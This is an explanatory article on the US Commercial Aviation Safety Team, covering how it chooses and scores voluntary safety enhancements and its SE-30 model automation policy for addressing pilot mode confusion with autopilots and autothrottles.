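# The Commercial Aviation Safety Team and cockpit automation: voluntary safety measures agreed by industry and government

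## What is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team?

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) is a partnership of US government agencies, airline associations, manufacturers and unions that works to prevent fatal airline accidents. Its members study accidents and incidents, agree on remedies and carry them out voluntarily. CAST formed during 1997 and 1998 with the aim of cutting the US fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years, and it continues as one of several teams within the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. Its members include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation. By 2018 members had adopted more than 100 numbered remedies, which CAST calls safety enhancements (SEs), according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The FAA credits CAST, together with new aircraft and new regulations, with an 83 percent fall in the risk of death on US airlines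 between 1998 and 2008.

Some of the enhancements address the problem of pilots losing track of what the cockpit automation is doing. The main one is SE-30, which covers airline automation policy.

### Cockpit automation and mode confusion

An airliner's autopilot moves the surfaces that pitch and bank the aircraft. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine power. Both follow targets that the pilots set. For a short-term change, such as a controller's instruction to turn or stop climbing, a pilot sets a knob on a control panel. For longer-term guidance, the pilots type the route, speeds and altitude limits into the flight management system, a computer that then guides the aircraft along the planned path.

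A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and which target it follows. One mode holds an altitude, another holds a rate of descent, and another follows the vertical path stored in the flight management system. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Boeing researchers cited in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008).

The mode also determines whether the autopilot or the autothrottle controls airspeed, as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), the final report on SE-30, explains. In cruise or on approach, the autopilot holds the path and the autothrottle holds the speed. In a climb at fixed power or a descent at idle, thrust cannot be adjusted to control speed, so the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot with the wrong arrangement in mind can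 make a sensible correction and get a bad result, because the autothrottle is still set to do something else. The aircraft may then end up in a poor energy state, meaning a combination of speed, height and thrust from which it cannot hold its intended path.

Pilots learn the current mode from the mode annunciations, short text labels on the main flight display. These labels matter because the automation often changes modes without any pilot action, for instance from climbing to holding altitude when the aircraft reaches the selected height. The Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites found that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box appeared briefly around each new label. In a simulator experiment reported in 1995, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The labels changed as normal, but 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly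 from the intended path.

Mode confusion occurs when pilots believe the automation is in a different mode from the actual one, or when they know the mode but misunderstand what it will do. A DC-9 captain described a case of the first kind in a February 2007 report. The first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb. Light turbulence masked the slow climb, and the crew noticed only when an alert went off, with the aircraft 250 feet too high.

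Misunderstanding what a mode will do is harder to guard against, as the first of the 50 incidents in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team report shows. An Airbus was descending toward its destination at night. Air traffic control had cleared it to cross a point at 13,000 feet, and the crew had entered that restriction correctly. The flight management system was guiding the aircraft laterally and vertically and predicted it would cross at exactly 13,000 feet.

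One of the pilots was a check airman supervising a captain new to the aircraft. At about 24,000 feet he began to discuss the coming approach, and the two of them tried out ways of selecting it in the computer, picking an approach, reselecting the runway, then picking the approach again. On this aircraft, changing the runway or approach deleted the crossing altitude from the arrival. The aircraft kept descending, but it was no longer programmed to reach 13,000 feet by the crossing point. When the pilots looked up, they had just passed that point and were descending through 17,000 feet. The other pilot pushed the nose down by hand, disconnected the autothrottle and extended the speed brakes. Traffic was light, no conflict arose, and the controllers said nothing.

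The annunciations were correct throughout because the mode had not changed, but a target within it had disappeared. The crew could have noticed this by comparing the aircraft's height with the clearance, though not by watching the annunciations more closely. The check airman already knew about this trap and regularly warned new pilots about it. He wanted Airbus to change the programming and said that someone should be watching the aircraft at all times. CAST's reviewers commented only on the crew, who they said had lost awareness of the arrival when they turned their attention to the approach. One can read the incident as a fault of either design or cockpit discipline.

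### The crashes and commissions of the 1990s

CAST began in response to public concern about American airliner crashes, which had many different causes, and not specifically to address automation. Concern about automation was already strong by then, however. In April 1994 an Airbus A300 crashed on approach to Nagoya, Japan, after its crew and its autopilot had worked against each other, and in June 1996 an FAA Human Factors Team published a report on the interfaces between crews and modern flight decks.

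Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died, according to Robert Matthews, an FAA safety analyst who took part in CAST's work for years (AeroSafety World, 2007). The two worst crashes of 1996 had nothing to do with autopilots. A ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people, and TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 aboard (Arkansas Online, 2007). Large-airline accidents killed 380 people that year, the most in 11 years, according to *Aviation Safety and Security* (1997) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

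The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, appointed by President Clinton and led by Vice President Al Gore, reported on 12 February 1997. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) called for government and industry to cut the fatal accident rate "by a factor of five within ten years", which is the 80 percent goal. The rate was already very low, at 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, but it had stopped falling about two decades earlier. Because traffic was growing, a flat rate would mean more crashes. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000) later estimated that, if the rate stayed flat, fatal commercial accidents in the United States would rise from an average of six a year in 1994–96 to nine a year by 2007.

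To reach the goal, the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security wanted companies to monitor and improve their own performance. It thought that relying on hands-on inspection by the FAA was neither realistic nor desirable in so large an industry. Its main example was Boeing's plan to modify the rudders of hundreds of 737s. Boeing had not waited for a mandate, and the commission expected it to finish many of the modifications before the government could complete a rule requiring them. The commission wrote that government would keep its authority under such partnerships and should fully enforce the law against companies unwilling to be partners.

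In December 1997 the National Civil Aviation Review Commission, which Congress had created, also endorsed the 80 percent goal. It complained that aviation had many separate safety efforts but no agreed strategy, so priorities kept shifting. It asked the FAA and the industry to write a single plan, with priorities based on quantitative analysis of safety data, and to develop "tools beyond the simple enforcement of rules". The FAA responded with Safer Skies, a program that Gore announced with the transportation secretary and the FAA administrator on 14 April 1998. It had separate agendas for commercial aviation, private flying and cabin safety.

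The commercial agenda listed six problems:

- controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water
- loss of control
- accidents during approach and landing
- runway incursions, such as a vehicle or a second aircraft straying onto a runway in use
- engine failures that throw out debris
- weather

Automation, which is not on the list, became a concern later, when CAST's experts studied loss of control and found that mode confusion was one of the factors in several major accidents.

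### Why sources give two founding years

The FAA and most reference works date CAST to 1997. William Bozin, then a safety director at the Air Transport Association, the trade body of the large US airlines, gives a more detailed account in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. By his account, his association, Boeing and the Air Line Pilots Association founded an Industry Safety Strategy Team in January 1997 and deliberately left the government out at first. Over the year they brought in Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and the engine makers, and in December they published a safety agenda. Early in 1998 the group renamed itself the Commercial Aviation Safety Strategy Team and began talks with the FAA about merging their efforts. In mid-1998 the two sides gave up on cooperating as separate parties and created a joint body, CAST, which wrote its charter and elected its first co-chairs that fall.

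Matthews gives a different account in AeroSafety World, in which the FAA and NASA helped to form the strategy team and CAST was already directing its first expert group in the fall of 1997. Bozin is probably right about the sequence, since he wrote while that first round of work was still under way and a news item from the time in Flight International supports him. It lists only companies, trade associations and the pilots' union as members of the strategy team, and describes the FAA as backing the initiative from outside. So the industry group and the national goal date from 1997, and government and industry came together as one team in 1998.

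For anyone who wants to copy the model, it matters that airlines, manufacturers and pilots had a common agenda before the regulator joined. Bozin notes that the commercial part of Safer Skies closely matched that agenda.

### Members, decisions and promises

The membership has changed a little over the years. The reference entry *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)* lists the FAA, NASA, the Department of Defense and Canada's civil aviation authority as government members. Two pilots' organizations and the air traffic controllers' union represent employees. The industry members are Boeing, Airbus, General Electric on behalf of all engine makers, the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, and trade associations for airlines, airports and aerospace companies. Other organizations attend as observers; in 2007 these included a flight attendants' union and the International Civil Aviation Organization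 (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation.

The list includes no individual airlines or passenger groups. Airlines belong through their associations, but airline staff do much of the team's work and can lead it. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *New CAST Charter*, a senior vice president of Delta Air Lines became industry co-chair under a later charter, which set a new goal of halving the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025.

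CAST has two co-chairs, one from government and one from industry, and it decides by consensus. Each member organization's representative on the executive committee is a senior official who can commit the organization to specific actions. Joint teams of experts do the analysis first. A joint safety analysis team (JSAT) identifies problems and proposes remedies, and a joint safety implementation team (JSIT) assesses which remedies are feasible. CAST then approves or rejects the result. GAO found in 2000 that, before giving final approval, CAST asks participants to commit to carrying out and paying for the measures. Discussion is confidential, and nobody may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

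Matthews describes CAST in AeroSafety World as "strictly a voluntary group", but one in which every member is expected to support an agreement once the group has reached it. Members promise to take specific actions by a certain date and at an estimated cost. They take on no legal duty, and CAST cannot fine a member or revoke its license for failing to deliver. The FAA makes commitments too, because many enhancements require it to spend money or issue guidance. In 2000, some participants in Safer Skies, mostly from private flying, doubted that the agency would do its share.

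When an airline association agrees to an enhancement, each carrier still has to put it into its own manuals and training. The SE-30 report offers its model automation policy as an "exemplar" against which airlines may compare their own, and accepts that each carrier knows its own circumstances best.

### Rules, advisory circulars and safety enhancements

Three kinds of document can address the same hazard with very different force, and mode confusion has attracted all of them.

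A rule is binding law. The FAA normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final text. It can withdraw an airline's right to operate for failure to comply. Section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations is the rule for equipment that guides an aircraft automatically. The FAA amended it in 2006, for the first time since 1964, partly because studies had found that crews were not sufficiently aware of modes and mode changes.

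An advisory circular recommends a good practice or a way to meet a rule, but it is not binding. Circular 25.1329B, which accompanies the amended rule, suggests, for example, that when a waiting mode takes over, its label should flash or appear in a box for several seconds so that the crew notices.

A safety enhancement is an agreement among CAST's members. One that Rosenkrans quotes, from the team's 2003 work on loss of control, called for guidelines to eliminate mode confusion in new aircraft types and for a study of whether existing types could follow them. A manufacturer that disregards the rule cannot get its design approved, and one that disregards the circular has to satisfy the FAA in some other way. A manufacturer that disregards the enhancement would break its agreement with the other members but would not break the law.

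In practice the categories overlap. ICAO's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* (2006), in which the United States presented CAST to other governments, lists FAA circulars on standard cockpit procedures and crew training among the team's reference materials. Since March 2018, a rule has also required every scheduled US airline to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling its own risks. An airline may still decline a CAST measure, but according to the FAA, inspectors check whether the airline's system has considered the risks that CAST identified, and an airline that has not evaluated them may face closer surveillance.

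### Voluntary safety data

CAST began by studying accidents, which are rare. To find problems earlier, it now depends on three sources of information about flights that ended safely.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a confidential database of reports from pilots and others. NASA runs it and has no power to discipline pilots. The Airbus and DC-9 incidents above come from ASRS, as do all 480 records the SE-30 team selected for its study. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team report acknowledges that ASRS narratives vary greatly in quality and are likely to be incomplete. People report only what they noticed and chose to write down, so the database can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs.

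An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) collects reports from a particular airline's employees, who can admit an honest mistake without punishment. In an example the FAA gives from 2017, a crew used the program to report landing on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. The pilots talked freely, and the cause was found to be a flooded electrical box that had put out the runway lights and left only the taxiway lights on. Reckless conduct and flagrant violations are still subject to enforcement.

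In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the airline uses recorded data rather than reports. It routinely downloads the data from ordinary flights and searches them for events such as an excessive descent rate or an unstable approach. Duke (2003) told his fellow airline pilots in *Safer Skies Position Report* that CAST was still negotiating with airlines over how it could use ASAP and FOQA data. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program now pools such data, and by 2018 its information came from operators that accounted for 99 percent of US commercial airline operations.

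Recorded data and written reports provide different information about mode confusion. One pilot of the Airbus thought they had crossed the point more than 4,000 feet too high, while the other thought it was "a couple of thousand". A recorder would show the actual altitude, but not that both men believed the restriction was still in the computer.

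## How does the team choose its safety enhancements?

Before CAST adopts a measure, its experts break accidents down into events and describe in general terms what went wrong. The analysis team (JSAT) rates how well each possible remedy would work. The implementation team (JSIT) then rates how easily the industry could carry out the remedies and writes plans for the best ones.

CAST set out these steps in process handbooks, and two reports explain them in detail. CAST's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) describes how one study went from 192 proposed remedies to five approved projects. The General Aviation Joint Steering Committee, CAST's counterpart for private flying, later adopted the method, and its *Loss of Control, Approach and Landing, Final Report* (2012) gives the rating scales and formulas.

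### From accidents to problem statements

CAST starts by choosing a type of accident. GAO calculated that the six problems on the Safer Skies list accounted for about 79 percent of the 85 fatal US commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997. Loss of control, controlled flight into terrain, and approach and landing accounted for 58 of them. Weather, runway incursions and engine failures caused only nine but had the potential to cause many more. The FAA dealt separately with sabotage, structural problems and exploding fuel tanks.

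The analysis team then selects cases. The first such team, on controlled flight into terrain, used ten well-documented accident reports from several countries, according to AeroSafety World. For each crash, the experts wrote a detailed sequence of events and looked for problems in it, including some that the official investigators had not explicitly noted. In the version that the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee describes, a problem can be a failure of hardware or software, or a person's error, poor decision or departure from procedure. If the experts think a problem contributed to the accident, they explain why and then reword it so that it could apply to other flights. CAST calls the result a standard problem statement.

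The Airbus descent described earlier can illustrate this step, though the breakdown here is not CAST's own. The crew reselected the runway, the computer deleted the crossing altitude, and neither pilot compared the aircraft's height with the clearance. An expert who focuses on the pilots might write "crew did not monitor the flight path", which leads to better training, while one who focuses on the computer might write "system removed a crew entry without an alert", which leads to a design change. So even before anyone scores anything, the wording limits which remedies the team will consider.

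Ten crashes are also a small sample, so one unusual accident makes up a tenth of the evidence. The preference for well-documented cases overrepresents countries that investigate thoroughly. Airline crashes are too rare to sample the way the private-flying group did. That group had 279 accidents to choose from, so it could draw cases at random and analyze 30 for each of three classes of aircraft.

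### How experts score a remedy

For each problem statement the analysis team proposes remedies, which CAST calls interventions. It rates them on three scales that run from 0 to 6:

- Power (P) is the importance of the problem in the accident, combined with the ability of the remedy to resolve it.
- Confidence (C) is how strongly the experts believe that people and equipment would perform as expected once the remedy was in place.
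- Applicability (A) is how often the problem is likely to recur in future flying.

The team combines the three ratings into a single figure for overall effectiveness (OE):

OE = P × C/6 × A/6 = (P × C × A)/36

Dividing by 6 turns confidence and applicability into fractions, so they can lower the power rating but never raise it. The highest possible result is 6.

According to the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee, some CAST experts used the power rating to score how much a problem had mattered, while others used it to score how well the remedy would work. A weak remedy for a decisive problem could therefore get a high rating. After the approach and landing analysis, CAST split power into P1, for the importance of the problem, and P2, for the strength of the remedy, and combined the two arithmetically. The effectiveness ratings in that analysis predate this change.

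The implementation team then scores feasibility on six scales. These are the values in the private-flying version:

| Element | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Existing technology | Some development needed | Major development needed |
| Financial | Under $100 million | $100–250 million | Over $250 million |
| Operational | Minimal change to operations | Modest change | Major change |
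| Schedule | Fully in place within 2 years | 2–5 years | Over 5 years |
| Regulatory | No policy change | New guidance only | New or amended rule |
| Sociological | Political support | Neutral | Political opposition |

The average of the six is the feasibility rating (F). In the approach and landing study, working groups of three or four people proposed the values, and the whole team then revised them until everyone agreed. Finally, the team multiplies OE by F and ranks the remedies by the resulting score, which can be at most 18.

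Reasonable experts could easily differ by one point when rating their confidence in a remedy, and that difference can decide whether the remedy passes. A hypothetical remedy rated 5 for power, 4 for confidence and 3 for applicability has an overall effectiveness of 60/36, or 1.67. With a feasibility of 2.67, its final score is 4.4. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team report of 2001 used a cutoff of 5.1, so this remedy would fail. If the experts had rated their confidence 5 instead of 4, it would have scored 5.6 and passed.

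The cutoff is also a matter of judgment. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014) explains how a later team chose 4.7. The experts picked a natural break in the finished ranking. They also wanted a reasonable balance of design, training and airline operations above the line, and about the same share of successful remedies as in earlier studies. These are sensible ways to plan a work program, but they mean that a score of 4.8 has no fixed meaning outside the study that produced it.

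The feasibility scales favor voluntary measures. A remedy that needs a new rule gets 1 point on the regulatory scale, while one that needs no change of policy gets 3. If the rule would take more than five years to have full effect, the remedy also gets 1 on the schedule scale. Even with top marks on everything else, its average is then 2.33 instead of 3, which lowers its final score by 22 percent. CAST can still adopt it if it is effective enough, but an equally effective measure that airlines can start next year will rank higher.

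The people who score the remedies also have a stake in the result. The 2001 team's charter asked for senior representatives of the organizations that the remedies would affect or that might have to carry them out. They know what an airline or a factory can manage, and their agreement makes the work more likely to happen. But they could also give a low score to a remedy that would cost their employers money. The unions and the FAA can object because decisions require consensus, but nobody from outside CAST and its participants checks the scores.

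### From scores to plans with owners and dates

Individual interventions are usually too narrow to manage one by one, so the implementation team groups them by theme. The 2001 team sorted its 192 interventions into 20 projects and gave high priority to the 13 with at least one intervention at or above the cutoff. Existing work, mostly by the team on controlled flight into terrain, already covered six of these. The 2001 team merged another, on standard operating procedures, into other projects and recommended one on equipment that monitors the condition of aircraft parts for research. The remaining five projects covered aircraft design, flight crew training, flight deck equipment, maintenance procedures and safety culture.

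The team writes a detailed implementation plan for each surviving project, with a statement of work, a list of outputs, the actions and resources each output needs, deadlines, and indicators of success. One organization leads the whole project, checks progress at agreed milestones, and tells CAST if resources run short. Each output also has its own lead organization.

CAST approves the work in stages and labels the approvals with letters. It first approves an outline, which the 2001 team called a "plan for a plan", and later a summary with costs and schedule. Before the last approval, step G, members take the full plan back to their organizations and reconfirm the resources they have promised. Deadlines are often counted in months from step G, so "G + 24" means two years after final approval.

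Counting every approved project as new safety work would overestimate what CAST added. Of the four actions in the 2001 maintenance project, three were FAA guidance with completion dates between March 1997 and April 1998, about three years before the team published its report. The project openly aimed to re-emphasize existing rules and procedures, and there may have been good reason to do so.

Since 2015, CAST has usually given both parts of the work to a single joint safety analysis and implementation team, as the list of public reports in SKYbrary's *CAST Reports* shows.

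### Fatality risk

CAST also needs to predict how much its measures will achieve together. The 2001 team expected its projects and those of the team on controlled flight into terrain to eliminate no more than half of US approach and landing accidents, even if airlines and manufacturers fully adopted them. A drawback of counting accidents is that a crash that kills one passenger counts as much as one that kills everybody.

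CAST's outcome measure, fatality risk, corrects for this by counting the share of people aboard who die in each accident. An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, and one that kills half of them counts as 0.5. The fatality risk is the sum of these shares divided by the number of flights, which is roughly the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. Aircraft size makes no difference, so the loss of all 20 people on a commuter aircraft counts as much as the loss of all 300 on a wide-body jet.

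The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose three fatal accidents happen in 10 million flights, and experts judge how likely a certain remedy would have been to prevent each one.

| Accident | Aboard | Killed | Share killed | Effectiveness of remedy | Credit if every aircraft has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| C | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
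| Total | | | 1.55 | | 0.74 |

The fatality risk is 1.55 planeloads in 10 million flights, or 0.155 per million. The credit for the remedy would be 0.74 planeloads if every aircraft had it. If only half of the fleet has it, the credit is 0.37, or 24 percent of the fatality risk, and the predicted risk falls to 0.118 per million flights. The remedy works best against accident C, but this adds almost nothing to the credit. A measure that was certain to prevent C, and was on every aircraft, would prevent a third of the accidents but cut fatality risk by only 3 percent.

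By 2014 CAST's experts were also comparing each measure's cost with its chance of preventing at least one US crash with no survivors. They estimated the cost of such a crash at about $1 billion, using the Department of Transportation's figure of $9.1 million per death.

### The loss-of-control study of 2000–2003

In June 2000, GAO noted that loss of control was the largest cause of fatal accidents on large US airlines, though controlled flight into terrain was the leading cause worldwide. CAST analyzed loss of control the same year. The experts found mode confusion, and they also found that in a number of the accidents the crew had failed to recognize or prevent an upset, in which the aircraft pitches or banks far outside its normal range, and then could not recover. The implementation team finished its report and plans in February 2003.

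Three of the adopted measures dealt with automation. SE-30 called for airlines to set a clear policy on its use. SE-31 called for them to train pilots to handle upsets and stalls and to manage the aircraft's energy state. SE-32 covered the autopilots and autothrottles of future aircraft. Other measures from the same study had little to do with automation. For example, SE-27 was meant to improve how safety decisions are ranked by risk, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Implementation Plan for Policies and Procedures* (2003).

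The numbers of the 2003 report's proposals are easy to confuse with SE numbers. SE numbers form a single series in CAST's overall plan, covering adopted measures from all its teams, so the report's proposal 36, on mode confusion in new aircraft types, is not SE-36. Part of a measure can also get a new number when CAST divides it. SE-31 originally included research into how well existing simulators could teach upset recovery, and CAST later moved that work to its research program as SE-86.

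For SE-31, for example, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Implementation Plan for Training* (2003) set a 24-month deadline for the airlines' trade association to assemble a complete set of training material. Part 121 carriers, which fly scheduled or large-aircraft services under that part of the federal regulations, then had 12 months to start teaching it in classrooms and simulators. The FAA would issue a bulletin recommending the material, and the trade association would track how many carriers adopted it. The plan also called on the FAA to amend its rules to make the classroom training compulsory.

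The team estimated the total cost at about three person-years and $500,000, which is close to the combined estimate for writing the material and doing the simulator research. The team wrote only that the cost of the training itself, which would take up thousands of pilots' time, would vary with the size of the fleet and the number of crews.

For SE-32, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) instead built on changes that a government and industry committee was already drafting to the rule on flight guidance equipment. *Implementation Plan for Autoflight Features in New Airplane Designs* (CAST, 2003) lists five aims for new aircraft. One is that the autopilot should give way when a pilot pushes hard on the controls, which would help in a struggle between crew and autopilot like the one at Nagoya. Another is that the crew should get an alert if the aircraft's response differs significantly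 from the command given to the autopilot. CAST's design experts worked with the committee and made an amended rule the main output of their own plan. They allowed 180 days for the committee's recommendations and four years for the rule. The United States completed the new standards in 2006 (AeroSafety World, 2008), which was within that schedule.

The plan is less clear about who was in charge. It lists the FAA's aircraft certification office as the lead organization on its first page, but two pages later it lists the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body.

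Both plans give scores for 2007, for 2020 and for full implementation. SE-31 scores 13.0 in all three cases, while SE-32 scores 0.0, 1.1 and 5.4. Neither plan gives a unit, but the numbers are probably percentages of the risk removed. If the SE-32 score rises in proportion to the share of aircraft with the new features, CAST expected about a fifth of the fleet to have them by 2020. The team wrote that new aircraft would be a tiny part of the fleet in 2007, so it knew when it adopted SE-32 that the measure would not help meet the ten-year goal.

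The scores for SE-31 are harder to defend. A score of 13.0 for 2007 means full credit within about four years, and the same score for 2020 means that the training would lose none of its effect. Yet the team listed among the plan's risks that airlines might ignore the material or not accept the cost, and that the FAA's own inspectors might ignore it. It answered that many carriers already gave such training and that cooperation would spread it. That was plausible, but the score makes no allowance for the chance that the training would not spread.

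### Checking predictions against what happened

It is hard to tell from the accident record whether a score of 13.0 was right. At the mid-1990s average of six fatal accidents a year, a measure that prevented 13 percent of them would prevent less than one a year, and the total varies by more than that by chance. GAO warned in 2000 that fatal accidents were too rare to test individual measures and recommended other indicators. Of the five Safer Skies teams that had begun implementing measures by then, only one had developed an indicator of whether its measures worked. CAST's tracking system was not detailed enough to show how far its members had carried out the measures.

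By May 2001 CAST had a group for this work, the Joint Implementation Measurement Team, which later became the Joint Implementation Measurement Data Analysis Team (JIMDAT). For each project, the implementation teams have to give it the predicted effectiveness, the problem statements that the project addresses, and the milestones. The group can then compare progress with what was promised and advise CAST on what to do next. JIMDAT also follows research. In one plan for work on cockpit systems, CAST asked it to compare research results with the risk reduction from measures already adopted and to recommend technology for future use.

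JIMDAT can check milestones to see whether someone published a bulletin or delivered a course, but it needs data from ordinary flights to learn whether pilots fly differently afterward. The same data can show a hazard before it kills anyone. GAO had pointed out that the causes of past accidents might not entirely predict the causes of future ones, especially as traffic grew and technology changed.

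In CAST's 2001 approach and landing study, proposals to collect recorded flight data through Flight Operational Quality Assurance were either left unrated or scored below the cutoff. The scoring scales may explain this, since they measure how well a remedy would have prevented a particular crash, and a database does not prevent a crash by itself. The idea survived because the team on controlled flight into terrain had already adopted it.

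The FAA began to pool such data through ASIAS in 2007. Analysts can use it to track how often an event such as an unstable approach occurs across the country, and whether it becomes less common after CAST acts. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team report of 2014 lists a review of ASIAS data among the tasks in a measure on training for go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The FAA also hosts InfoShare, a regular closed meeting where airline safety staff describe problems they have met and what they did about them, so that other airlines can check whether they have the same problems. A pilot's account can explain why a crew misread a mode, which analysts cannot learn from a count of altitude deviations.

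The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General has examined ASIAS twice. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that the program had advanced but still lacked more sophisticated capabilities, and that the FAA's own safety inspectors had only limited access to the program's confidential data. Congress ordered a second review in 2018, and the office published it on 10 March 2021. That review again found progress but concluded that the FAA still had work to do to predict, rank and communicate safety risks, according to the summary in the International Federation of Airworthiness' *FAA has made progress in Implementing ASIAS* (2021).

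Fourteen years after the program began, experts still had to judge which hazards to tackle first, even with pooled data. The restrictions on inspectors also reflect an agreement that CAST depends on, under which airlines hand over records of their own mistakes and the FAA does not use them for punishment. An inspector with full access could compare an airline's flights with the measures it is supposed to have adopted, but the airline might then stop sharing the data.

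## What automation policy did the team recommend to airlines?

SE-30 gave airlines a model automation policy. Its central principle is that pilots who do not understand what the automation is doing should stop trying to correct it and instead control the aircraft more directly until the aircraft is back on its intended path. A working group, the SE-30 Data Review Team, wrote the policy after comparing airlines' existing policies with pilots' accounts of flights that had gone wrong. The fifth revision of its final report, from August 2008, includes both the policy and the scores behind it, so outsiders can check much of the reasoning.

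The measure grew out of the 2003 loss-of-control study. According to CAST's *SE30 DIP Rev 1 LOC Human Factors and Automation* (2006), it was meant to encourage Part 121 carriers to adopt consensus policies on mode awareness and energy state, "as appropriate to their respective operations". CAST set up the team in late 2005 and limited its work to mode confusion because a separate committee was already studying automation more broadly. SKYbrary's *SE030* (2022) lists the measure as completed and credits the airlines' trade association with distributing the report.

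### How the team gathered its evidence

FAA analysts began with a keyword search of four databases, limited to Part 121 flights. The databases were the National Transportation Safety Board's accident records, ASRS, and two FAA files, one on pilot deviations and one on accidents and incidents. The analysts found about 1,700 records and passed 1,100 to the team, which read each one and kept 480 that were relevant and detailed enough to analyze. Experts from several airlines and two manufacturers then chose 50 for closer study. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team report does not explain how they chose them.

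The search covered the years 2000 to 2006, excluded mechanical failures and focused on crews interacting with automation. The reviewers rated the risk as high in 19 of the 50 incidents, moderate in 13 and low in 18. Thirty-one of the 50 happened during descent, arrival or approach, when a crew has to descend and slow down at the same time while controllers may keep changing the plan.

The team also asked airlines for their automation policies and summarized them without naming the airlines. It then carried out a gap analysis, in which reviewers compared each incident with a list of good practices taken from those policies. They marked each practice as followed by the pilots, not followed, or not applicable.

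The team concluded that in almost all cases the pilots either misread what the automation was doing or could not use it to correct the error. Crews who switched to another level of automation often made the problem worse. This was true whether the pilots or the equipment had started the problem.

The two root causes the team named were inadequate training and knowledge of the systems, and an unexpected mismatch between the automation and the situations pilots met in their normal work. In one incident, a departure procedure required an Airbus A320 to turn almost 180 degrees soon after takeoff. The autopilot started the turn about half a mile late. The first officer disconnected it and finished the turn by hand, but the aircraft still overshot the limit by 0.8 miles. The experts thought the procedure was unsuited to automated flight.

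### What the airlines' own policies contained

The team sorted the statements in the airlines' policies into 51 elements under seven topics and recorded which elements each carrier's policy included. Across the 17 carriers in the table, it found 245 of 867 possible entries, or 28 percent. Two carriers had 25 elements each, the policy with the fewest had two, and the median was 12.

A policy with all 51 elements would not be ideal, because some of them conflict. Three carriers told pilots to use the highest level of automation that still let them keep up their basic flying skills, while one told them to use the lowest level suitable for the maneuver. Another four elements are definitions of four levels of automation, so a carrier could add four to its score by numbering its levels. An airline may also have put an instruction in its manual for a particular aircraft type instead of its general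 policy. The low total still suggests that airlines had no common idea of what an automation policy should cover.

Coverage was best for situational awareness and levels of automation, each with about a third of the possible entries, and worst for monitoring, with 17 percent. The table below compares nine of the elements with what the crews did in the 50 incidents.

| Practice | Carriers with it in their policy (of 17) | Crews that followed it | Crews that did not |
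|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the level of automation that fits the task | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| Intervene when the aircraft does not do as intended | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Make clear who controls the aircraft | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| Stay aware of the situation and the modes | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Cross-check the result of settings and changes | 8 | 8 | 36 |
| Tell the other pilot before an input that alters the flight path | 6 | 5 | 21 |
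| Confirm, activate, monitor, intervene | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Keep at least one pilot watching the flight path | 2 | 14 | 23 |
| Do not tackle an automation problem from the same level | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The last two columns leave out incidents in which the reviewers thought the practice did not apply. Both columns are based on the reviewers' marks for each incident, because a few of the printed totals are wrong. For cross-checking, the team printed 26 failures instead of 36, so the success rate came out as 24 percent instead of 18.

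Twelve of the 17 policies let the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path while the other pilot monitors, choose the level of automation. This was the most common element, and the team identified it as the weak point in existing policies. Pilots can choose a suitable level only if they know what the automation is doing, and the crews in the incidents usually did not. Few carriers gave pilots a rule for that situation. Only two warned against responding to an automation problem out of habit at the same level of automation. Only one required both pilots to call out when they were 1,000 feet from a cleared altitude.

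The monitoring part of the table has a mistake that the team apparently missed. It lists the same seven elements as the situational awareness part, but with different marks. For instance, two carriers have an entry for keeping one pilot on the flight path under situational awareness, but none does under monitoring. In the gap analysis, the monitoring topic has seven different elements, such as scanning the instruments and watching the other pilot, so someone probably pasted the wrong labels into the airline table. The row totals for this topic also add up to 23, while the column totals add up to 20. These errors hardly change the overall figure of 28 percent, but the table doesn't show which monitoring instructions the airlines had.

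### The recommended policy

The model policy begins with the instruction to "fly the airplane". Pilots who are unsure about the modes or the energy state should go back to a level of automation they understand better, rather than let the aircraft continue on an unstable or unpredictable path while they look for the cause. They should return the aircraft to its intended path and speed before re-engaging the rest of the automation.

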